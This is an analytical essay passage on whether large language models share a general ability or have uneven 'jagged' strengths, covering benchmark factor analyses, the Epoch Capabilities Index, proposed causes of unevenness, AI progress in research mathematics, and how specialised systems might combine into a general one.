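Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable, and none covered spatial ability, which a full human test battery would include. Ilić and Gignac call the result "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or learned achievement.

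Later work has mostly found a large shared dimension as well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models. The structure that best predicted held-out answers combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark, but a general factor alone did almost as well (average error 0.23 against 0.21).

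Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three in a study of 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes several skills, including mathematics and following instructions. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such results conflict partly because the sets of tests are not diverse enough. Trade-offs between specific skills can also exist alongside a general factor. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), models that did better on a common-sense test than expected from their general level tended to do worse on a test of factual accuracy.

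### How unrelated abilities can look like one

A general factor describes a pattern in the scores but doesn't identify its cause. The table below lists a translation score and then a chess score for each of twelve invented models. Every tenfold increase in computing power adds 20 points to both scores. The scores are otherwise unrelated, so among models with the same computing power, those that translate well are no more likely to play chess well.

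| Computing power | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Correlation within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 | 0 |
| 10 units | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 | 0 |
| 100 units | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 | 0 |

Across all twelve models, the two scores correlate at 0.73, which is exactly the average Ilić and Gignac found. With twelve unrelated abilities of this kind instead of two, the formula above would give a "general factor" that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation. So figures as high as the published ones can arise simply because models with more computing power are better at everything.

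A study that held computing power fixed would examine one row at a time and, in the invented data, find no correlation. If such a study found a correlation in real data, something other than computing power would have to explain it, such as better training data or an ability that several tests draw on.

A correlation that disappeared when computing power was held fixed would be harder to interpret. More computing power might improve scores by building a general ability, in which case the adjustment would remove much of that ability along with the trend. Similarly, comparing children only with others of the same age hides most of the growth in their vocabulary. So although a correlation that survives the adjustment is evidence of a further shared cause, the disappearance of the correlation does not prove that the abilities are separate.

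### What survives adjustment for size and date

Companies rarely publish how much computing power went into their leading models, so researchers usually adjust for something related to it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. For 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns predicted each score from the model's size, then correlated the prediction errors across tasks. Krakauer instead removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 well-known models on five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did much the same for 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, some of which imitate paid work.

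| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Model size and release date explain part of the pattern, but most of it remains after adjusting for them. That is evidence against the simplest alternative, in which bigger or newer models are better at everything and nothing else links their abilities. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the adjustments are crude. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how much text they trained on, and therefore in how much computing power their training used. Many open models are also modified copies of a few originals, as Hardy and colleagues point out, so thousands of models provide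 much less evidence than the same number of independently developed models would.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor explains 72 per cent of the common variation and rises with the number of parameters. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, this factor splits into two large ones that explain 41 and 36 per cent. But when Kearns used the S-shaped curve without including size, the two largest factors explained 41 and 37 per cent. The split therefore seems to come from the shape of the curve and gives little support to the claim about size.

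Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent after "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that the later figure rests on four models, too few to establish a trend.

He also reports that after he removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. He sees this as a sign of specialised abilities. However, the calculation would produce nearly the same average even without them. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in his general factor, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark must be offset by negative remainders on others. With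 exactly equal weights and equal leftover variation, the average correlation would be −0.25.

Zhu's results suggest that the general factor is a good but incomplete summary. The work-related benchmarks did not form their own factor. Yet when Zhu withheld one of them and predicted it from the rest, three factors usually gave slightly better predictions than one. Three factors did better with simple linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

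### Epoch AI's single scale

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, a chart with commentary from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend heavily on the range of models included, because two models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

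This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch AI uses models that took several to work out how difficult the benchmarks are relative to one another. In simplified form, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points better should score 73 per cent.

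Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025. The news site ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led the 198 listed models in June 2026 with 161 points, one ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI soon afterwards put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with the record. The top score thus rose 13 points in about five months, whereas Epoch AI had previously estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

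The index shows that models are improving quickly over a wide range of tests. It cannot show that a single ability lies behind the improvement, because Epoch AI assumes one dimension in order to calculate it. (Its ranking also depends on the choice of benchmarks, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call arbitrary.)

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines that assumption in another analysis of the same kind of data. The largest dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second, barely significant dimension picks out models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025.

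The same post describes two possible explanations for the large dimension. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

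The difference between the two worlds matters less for the question of route than it first appears. In both, abilities would rise together, and machines could pass people in one field after another. In the contingent world, though, this would last only as long as developers had the money and data to work on every ability, and an ability that nobody worked on might not improve at all. Even the abilities that developers measure may not all improve together, since Hardy and colleagues found that gains from scale on one benchmark can come with losses on another.

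### Abilities that drop out of the analysis

All these correlations compare models with one another, not with people, so a strong general factor is compatible with a large gap that all models share. Suppose three models score 300, 400 and 500 in chess and 40, 50 and 60 in cooking. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but compared with a person who scores 100 in both, all three models are savants, far better at chess and worse at cooking.

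Factor analysis also has trouble with abilities that machines lack completely. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores do not vary, so researchers cannot calculate the test's correlation with others and have to leave it out. Krakauer makes this point about benchmarks that the best models have almost mastered, but it applies equally to those that every model fails. Factor analysis is therefore least informative about the missing abilities, which matter most to anyone who expects machines to remain savants.

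The choice of benchmarks adds to the difficulty, because researchers mostly use tasks that a program can score, and often ones that fit into text. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because requiring a score on it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. But the selection does not always favour the models. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them.

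Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a less familiar set of tasks, three tests that psychologists use on people. One uses puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though the figure is very uncertain because it comes from at most ten models. Models did better when the puzzles came as text, whereas people did better with pictures, solving 81 per cent of the picture puzzles but only about 44 per cent of the text versions in a small pilot study.

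In another test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it had only pictures and 0.99 when text accompanied them. The text contained no new information, so the model's difficulty was in using the pictures. But a model's overall score on the three new tests still correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, and the best models matched or exceeded people on the text versions. The results suggest a broad shared ability together with a weakness in vision that standard benchmarks partly hide.

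### Profiles against a human standard

One way to avoid choosing tests that suit machines is to fix the list of abilities first. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors did this in *A Definition of AGI*, taking their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes this as an advantage because psychologists developed the theory before the dispute about AI, and because a system cannot pass by excelling only in the few domains that suit it. Choosing the tests and weights within each domain still requires judgement. Covering ten domains also does not show that a system can handle conditions it has never met.

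Each domain is worth 10 points. GPT-5 scored 58 in total, more than double the 27 that GPT-4 had scored two years earlier. It gained in most domains, including mathematics, which rose from 4 to 10, and reasoning about new problems, which rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories, the kind of ability that a factor analysis would have had to leave out. The comparison supports the view that abilities tend to rise together, but storing long-term memories is a clear exception, and it matters for a great deal of human work.

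The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues puts a number on such unevenness. If *z* is a model's distance from the human average on a task, in human standard deviations and capped at 3 in either direction, the index is

*J* = √( (1/*N*) × Σ (*z* − *z̄*)² ),

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the model's average. With two tasks, *J* is simply half the distance between the two values. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics contest, on which the human average is 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its *z* is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. Its index is therefore (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.5.

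Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved on both tasks, especially the visual puzzles, where it passed the human average. Its index fell to 0.91. We would expect this if unevenness only determined the order in which AI abilities surpass human ones.

Two tasks are far too few to establish that, and Morris and colleagues use them only to explain the method. The contest has a maximum score, so no model can exceed a *z* of 2.5 in mathematics. As models approach that limit, the gap between the tasks tends to shrink even if the models are still improving at mathematics. The human baselines also differ, because people who enter a mathematics contest are much better at mathematics than the average adult.

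The index also depends heavily on which abilities the profile includes. The last column below adds an invented third task on which both models score −3, the lower limit.

| Model | *z* in mathematics | *z* in visual puzzles | Index with two tasks | Index with a third task at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 2.19 |

With the third task included, the newer model is more uneven than the older one, even though it is better at the first two tasks and no worse at the third. General ability and unevenness can rise together, as long as one ability stays the same.

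## Why abilities are uneven, and whether the gaps are closing

AI systems can stay weak at something for years because nobody has worked on it, or because the kind of system that developers build is bad at learning it. Neglect is easy to fix by collecting more data or rewarding the right answers, and the gap should then shrink. If the cause is the kind of system, the gap should persist until developers change the design, however much they spend on training.

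### Five proposed causes

Mathematics and programming are well suited to training with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program such as a proof checker or a software test marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. No program can mark a poster or a research plan nearly as reliably. If this explains the unevenness, models should be best at whatever is easiest to check, and a weak skill should improve soon after someone finds a way to check it automatically. Yudkowsky expects this. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi (2026) reports that when AI helped to prove the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test".

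Training data is also uneven. The internet holds a great deal of computer code and very little about how a particular warehouse runs. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming test problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. It had probably seen the earlier problems in training. If missing data causes a gap, adding that data should close it.

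Another possible cause is that language models do not keep learning after training. A released model's parameters stay the same until its developer trains a new version, so it can consult notes from earlier work but does not become more skilful with practice. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday, by contrast, may do the job well by Friday. This would explain why models are weak at jobs that people learn by doing, and it fits GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. A larger training run would not remove the cause, although good notes might hide much of the effect.

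Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, suspects a deeper problem. The Yale Review quotes him as saying, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," and calling this "a very fundamental thing". One symptom is that irrelevant details can lead models to wrong answers. In a problem that researchers at Apple used, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Oliver has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. In 2025, every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details added than on the originals. If Sutskever is right, users will keep finding variations that models fail on, even if developers train models on each new one.

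The last explanation is that machines are not built like brains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect lasting weaknesses for this reason. The Yale Review adds that people have bodies, seek out information and care about the results of their actions. It quotes a 2022 essay in which LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning say that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence. Current models are not a good test of that claim, because many also train on images and feedback about their answers.

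| Proposed cause | Where models should be weak | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards | Work that only people can judge | Automatic checks for more kinds of work |
| Uneven training data | Rare subjects and situations | Data of the missing kind |
| No learning after training | Jobs that people learn by doing them | Good notes, in part; otherwise a design that keeps learning |
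| Poor generalisation | Unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks | A better method of learning |
| Architecture unlike a brain's | Skills that brains evolved for, such as vision and movement | A different design |

Several causes can operate at once, and the same observation may fit more than one of them. Mathematics, for example, has both automatic checks and a vast written record. Comparing rival models is more informative. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's capability scale. It scored only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Verifiable rewards alone cannot explain why each company's model led in a different subject, because both subjects allow automatic checks. A limit shared by all language models cannot explain it either. The most likely explanation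 is that the companies chose different data and training.

GPT-6 Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the overall trend of 14 points a year, but such gaps can persist in later models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was still worse than its rivals at software engineering, though it could still be better at it than most people.

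### Unreliability on near-identical questions

A model that is much better at chess than at cooking is uneven between domains. A model can also answer a question correctly but fail when someone rewords it slightly. These are separate problems. A model that scores 90 per cent in every subject is equally good across domains, but it is hard to use if nobody can tell which tenth of its answers are wrong.

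*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, treats this local unreliability mathematically. Questions lie along a line, with similar questions close together. The AI knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from its nearest known answers on either side. The true answer varies randomly between those points, so the estimate is least reliable in the middle of a gap. For a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error at a distance *d* from one end is

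*d*(*X* − *d*) / *X*,

which averages *X*/6 over the whole gap.

Gans compares the known answers to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the walk on long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way, users meet an AI's large gaps more often than they would if every gap were equally likely to come up. If the known answers fall at random, the gap around a typical question is twice as long as the average gap.

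Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average span is then 2.5 metres and the average span underfoot is 3.4 metres, so their ratio is unchanged. Gans concludes that scaling makes an AI more reliable but leaves it just as uneven in relative terms, which helps explain why much better models still produce surprising failures.

But a user with a fixed standard may not care about relative unevenness. Someone who will accept any span under 6 metres should refuse the original bridge and can safely use the new one. If answers are placed randomly, with an average of λ per unit of length, the share of questions that fall in a gap longer than 1 unit is (1 + λ) × e^(−λ).

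| Known answers per unit of length | Average gap | Questions in a gap longer than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05% |

Relative unevenness is the same in every row, yet the unacceptable gaps almost disappear. So on Gans's own assumptions, scale eventually makes a system reliable enough to meet any fixed standard, though a surgeon's standard would take longer to meet than a copywriter's.

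Spacing the same number of known answers evenly would also help. It would halve the average error, which suggests that developers should look for large gaps and fill them. Gans also shows that an AI becomes much more useful if it can signal when it is unsure, because people can then avoid its weak spots. But the calculation assumes that coverage is equally dense everywhere, and Gans accepts that it isn't. A subject with almost no training data could remain hard for AI even as the average error fell.

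In the model, knowledge is also a collection of separate answers. But someone who has learned to add does not need to memorize each sum. A system that learned a rule perfectly would have no gaps within the rule's range, so it matters whether networks learn rules completely or only in part.

### What small networks learned of a two-layer task

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examined this with a game whose rules are known exactly. Each round shows a board with four weights in five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer is to predict what kind of board will come next, which depends only on slot 1. A slot 1 total of 12 or less makes the board low, 13 to 23 makes it neutral, and 24 or more makes it high.

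A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼. When it is on, the probabilities are ¼, ¼ and ½. To predict well, a network has to read slot 1 correctly and remember what earlier boards did to the switch.

Tsiokos trained small networks, of about 40,000 parameters, only on the prediction, without giving them the totals. He then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to each network's internal state to see which totals it could recover. For slot 1, the probe succeeded on 97–98 per cent of new boards, compared with 26–37 per cent before training. For the other four slots, which are not needed for the prediction, its accuracy fell from 24–37 per cent to 5–10 per cent. A more powerful probe still recovered those totals on about 38 per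 cent of boards, so the information was not necessarily lost. In another version of the game, where any slot could matter, the simple probe recovered all five totals on 88–95 per cent of boards.

On average, the networks' predictions were almost perfect. But for some specially constructed sequences of boards, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25, as large an error as having the switch in the wrong position would cause. A predictor that ignored history would have had a worst-case error of only 0.19.

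The networks also misclassified particular boards. Across three networks from a later round of the study, 92 per cent of the misclassified boards had slot-1 totals of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, right beside the cutoffs, although less than 4 per cent of all boards have such totals. A board with 12 in slot 1 looks much like one with 13 but belongs to a different category, and confusing the two is a small-scale version of failing on a reworded question.

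Extra training on boards near the cutoffs did not consistently fix the misreadings. Tsiokos had more success changing how the networks received or used information. The table shows how many of the 24,435 boards each of three networks misread.

| Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the exact probabilities instead of one random outcome | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |
| Feed the network's own estimates of the totals into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
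| Supply exact totals with a separate input for each value instead of as numbers | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |

Networks could also lose what they had learned. Tsiokos took networks that computed every total correctly and trained them further on the prediction alone. After a single training step, they got all five totals right on only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 sample boards. Continuing to train them on the totals as well largely prevented this.

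More data of the right kind did not reliably fix the errors, so a shortage of data does not fully explain the unevenness. Other changes removed many of the errors, so most were not caused by a fixed limit of neural networks. Some failures remained even with exact totals, and Tsiokos could not explain them all. The networks were tiny and played only one game, so large language models may fail for different reasons. If large language models learn mainly what their training requires, broad training should leave fewer parts of a subject unlearned, as it did for these networks when every slot mattered.

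### The peak in mathematics

In 2023, people mocked leading models for being unable to multiply reliably. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the level of the world's best high-school students (djbinder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*), and models then moved on to research mathematics.

In early 2026, mathematicians set AI ten research problems in an exercise called First Proof. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, a model then in training solved two of them at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. In a second round, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers, and four AI systems between them passed on seven of the ten problems, as Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. By August, an early version of GPT-6 Astra had produced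 new results on ten open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and on 6 October it published 722 papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to existing conjectures. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average computing used was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

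One of the October papers proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the unsettled zeros of a certain function lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. The paper showed that none lie in the outer quarter of the strip, where earlier work had excluded only a sliver at the edges. Forty-five days later Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the whole hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models, and the proof passed a computer check. According to djbinder, AI systems and people with heavy AI assistance solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

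These results are strong evidence that the models generalise well, at least within mathematics. Nobody had published solutions to the problems, so the models could not have memorised them. The models can also apply a method far from its original setting. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used a trick from ergodic theory, which he had himself used for years in unexpected settings. Sutskever may still be right that people need fewer examples than models do to learn a method in the first place.

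Yudkowsky points to a possible selection effect. As long as AI had solved only some famous problems, a sceptic could say that those were the ones that happened to suit machines. That is harder to say of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

Progress within mathematics is still uneven. The October model made no reported progress on about nine-tenths of the problems it attempted. Before the autumn results, the mathematician Daniel Litt predicted lasting unevenness of this kind in an Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. But failing to solve a problem that no human has solved is not a weakness compared with people. Mathematics would support the view that machines will stay savants only if machines kept failing at some part of it that mathematicians find manageable.

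The peak is where we would expect it to be from training on verifiable rewards. But automatic checks only make rapid progress possible and do not guarantee it. Finding flaws in software also has clear tests, since a researcher can check whether an attack works, yet the record there is more mixed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI accounts for most of the extra flaws disclosed in the programs cURL and OpenSSL in 2026, but for only a small share of the rise in Firefox and Microsoft products. It also found that discovery had sped up less for severe flaws than for minor ones.

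### Long work without an answer key

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require a model to gather context, use tools and produce work a colleague would accept. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when an Epoch researcher first tried this on his own job the previous February, AI failed every task. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led on a larger collection of tasks, with an average of 65 per cent. Epoch AI added the newest models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models it tested met the standard for an employee.

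The rise from nothing to 65 per cent compares scores that measure different things. The first test counted completed tasks, while the second gave credit for each requirement a model met. A model can meet most requirements and still complete very few tasks.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Unreliability at individual steps can therefore make a model weak in a whole domain. A model might be good at every step of a long job and still do the job poorly, because one bad step spoils the result. The same arithmetic means the weakness could disappear quickly. Between the last two rows, reliability at each step rises by only 9 points, but the success rate for the whole job more than doubles.

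Epoch AI's standard is also higher than the one that defines a savant system. Its employees are specialists, and a typical adult would probably fail many of the same tasks. The November result shows that the best public models could not replace these employees, but Epoch AI would have to give the tasks to ordinary people to show that the models were below the ordinary human level at office work.

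Other observers judged the same model by what it could do at its best. Ethan Mollick, who helped popularise the word "jagged", called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Mollick asked the model for the most impressive thing it could do, and then for a profitable business and original academic research. Someone who lets a model choose its task will mostly see its strengths, whereas employees usually have to do whatever work arrives.

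Open-ended scientific work is also hard to mark automatically. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of older models on 155 requests, such as to propose an experiment that could detect a new force of nature. Each model kept adding ideas until it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Models that did better on a similar test of general creativity usually did better on the scientific one (correlation 0.76). But the strongest models varied most from question to question, producing dozens of ideas for some and very few for others.

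This pattern may only reflect the larger numbers, rather than unevenness that grows with ability. If one model produces between 2 and 18 ideas per question and another between 7 and 63, the second has a much wider range, but the ratio between its best and worst questions is the same. Gans's model predicts this combination of a higher average and constant relative unevenness. The test also counts distinct ideas, with another AI model as one of the judges, so it does not establish how many a scientist would want to pursue.

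### Which old weaknesses have closed

The gap in mathematics closed fastest. Models went from unreliable multiplication to Olympiad gold in about two years, and to the Riemann hypothesis in about three and a half. Targeted training played a part. The researcher who ran OpenAI's First Proof attempt said that a primary focus of the new model's training was more rigorous thinking, and its results improved within days. But OpenAI describes the system behind its August results as a version of its next major model, so the skill did not require a separate program for mathematics. Broad progress also contributed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in most of the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*.

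Multiplication is a less clear case than the proofs suggest. A model that can run code can leave the calculation to a calculator, so users no longer see the weakness even if the network hasn't learned to multiply long numbers. Whether it has learned is unimportant for most practical purposes, but it matters a lot for the claim that networks generalise poorly, because a tool can hide a failure to learn a simple rule.

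Gemini 3 Pro's gains on visual puzzles suggest that vision has improved too. But one set of puzzles does not show that everyday vision has caught up, especially since GPT-5 had trouble using pictures without text.

Sensitivity to irrelevant details has lasted longer, and it predates chatbots. The Yale Review describes a 2018 finding about a network that classified skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Seven years later, a very different kind of network made mistakes when a problem mentioned the size of kiwis. A developer could raise a model's score on that test by training it on thousands of fruit problems with useless details, but the weakness would be gone only if the model also ignored kinds of distraction that were not in its training. The proofs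 of 2026 do not settle whether models can do this, because they show what models can do with carefully stated problems, sometimes after many failures on other problems.

Long-term memory did not measurably improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5, despite two years of larger models and better training. This is what one would expect if the cause is that models stop learning when training ends. Developers chose that design and could change it.

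## Whether savant systems can be combined into a general one, or build it

Savant systems might lead to a superintelligence either by becoming its parts or by building it. Even if every individual model has a gap, such as the lack of long-term memory, that gap need not limit a group of programs that can compensate for one another's weaknesses. A program that is good at AI research might also design a model without the gap. Sotos makes the stronger claim that some savant software must exist before a superintelligence can.

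### Whether the parts must come first

Sotos claims that biotechnology software must come first, which assumes that a superintelligence has to excel in "all domains of interest". But a few pages earlier he quotes Bostrom's definition, which uses "virtually all", and his own drawing of a superintelligence leaves out three of twenty domains, so biotechnology could be one of those three.

Suppose a system reaches the required level in 20 domains one at a time, and counts as a superintelligence once it has reached that level in 17. If every order is equally likely, there is a 15 per cent chance (3 in 20) that biotechnology is among the last three and so comes after superintelligence. Equal odds are unrealistic, because biotechnology attracts a lot of money and will probably come early, but that does not establish Sotos's claim that it must come before superintelligence.

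Even if a superintelligence needed every skill, a given skill might never exist as separate software. If one training run made a broad model superhuman at biotechnology and many other subjects, no one would have built a biotechnology savant first.

There are examples of both patterns. AlphaFold predicted protein structures well before any general system could, while the mathematical skill behind OpenAI's August 2026 results appeared in a version of the company's next major model. Listing which kind of system first surpassed experts in each domain would test Sotos's claim. If specialised programs nearly always came first, he would be right in practice. But a single domain in which a general system surpassed experts before any savant did would refute the claim that savants "must" come first, and research mathematics comes close to being one.

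### Sending each task to the right specialist

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes in detail how narrow programs could together form a general system. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of task-focused programs, which he calls services. Some do ordinary jobs such as translation, some coordinate the others, and some develop new services. The development services make the collection general, because they let it respond to an unfamiliar request by building something to handle it.

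Drexler suggests matching tasks with services using a technique common inside neural networks. The system represents every task and service as a list of numbers, or vector, so that similar ones point in similar directions. For example, if the first number stands for language and the second for chemistry, the job of translating a chemist's notes could be (3, 4). The system then sends each task to the nearest service. One measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

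| Service | Vector | Cosine with the task |
|---|---|---|
| General translator | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Chemistry program | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Translator of chemical patents | (4, 3) | 0.96 |

The patent translator gets the job. If it did not exist, the best match would be 0.80, and the system might ask a development service to build something better. Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover a space of tasks, with slower and more expensive development services handling the tasks that no tile covers. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, but search speed is not a serious obstacle. By 2018 an algorithm could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

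A harder problem is that nearness predicts, but doesn't guarantee, that a service will do the job well. Training can improve the prediction when something scores the results, but without scores the system may keep sending work to a service that does it badly.

Drexler's main reason for dividing the work is that human organisations do so. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and people can learn these separately because each requires little knowledge of the others. He also found it hard to imagine one system generalising across all human knowledge. There is less basis for that doubt now. In 2019, recognising faces and translating took separate networks, but single models now handle text, images and code. Some of the division of labour now happens inside these models, as it did in a 2017 translation network that Drexler describes,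 in which one component sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "experts".

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that a general system could emerge from a network of agents without anyone planning it. They call this "patchwork AGI", where AGI means a system that can do any task people routinely do, a stricter standard than "most tasks". In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One plans the work, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The planner then writes the summary.

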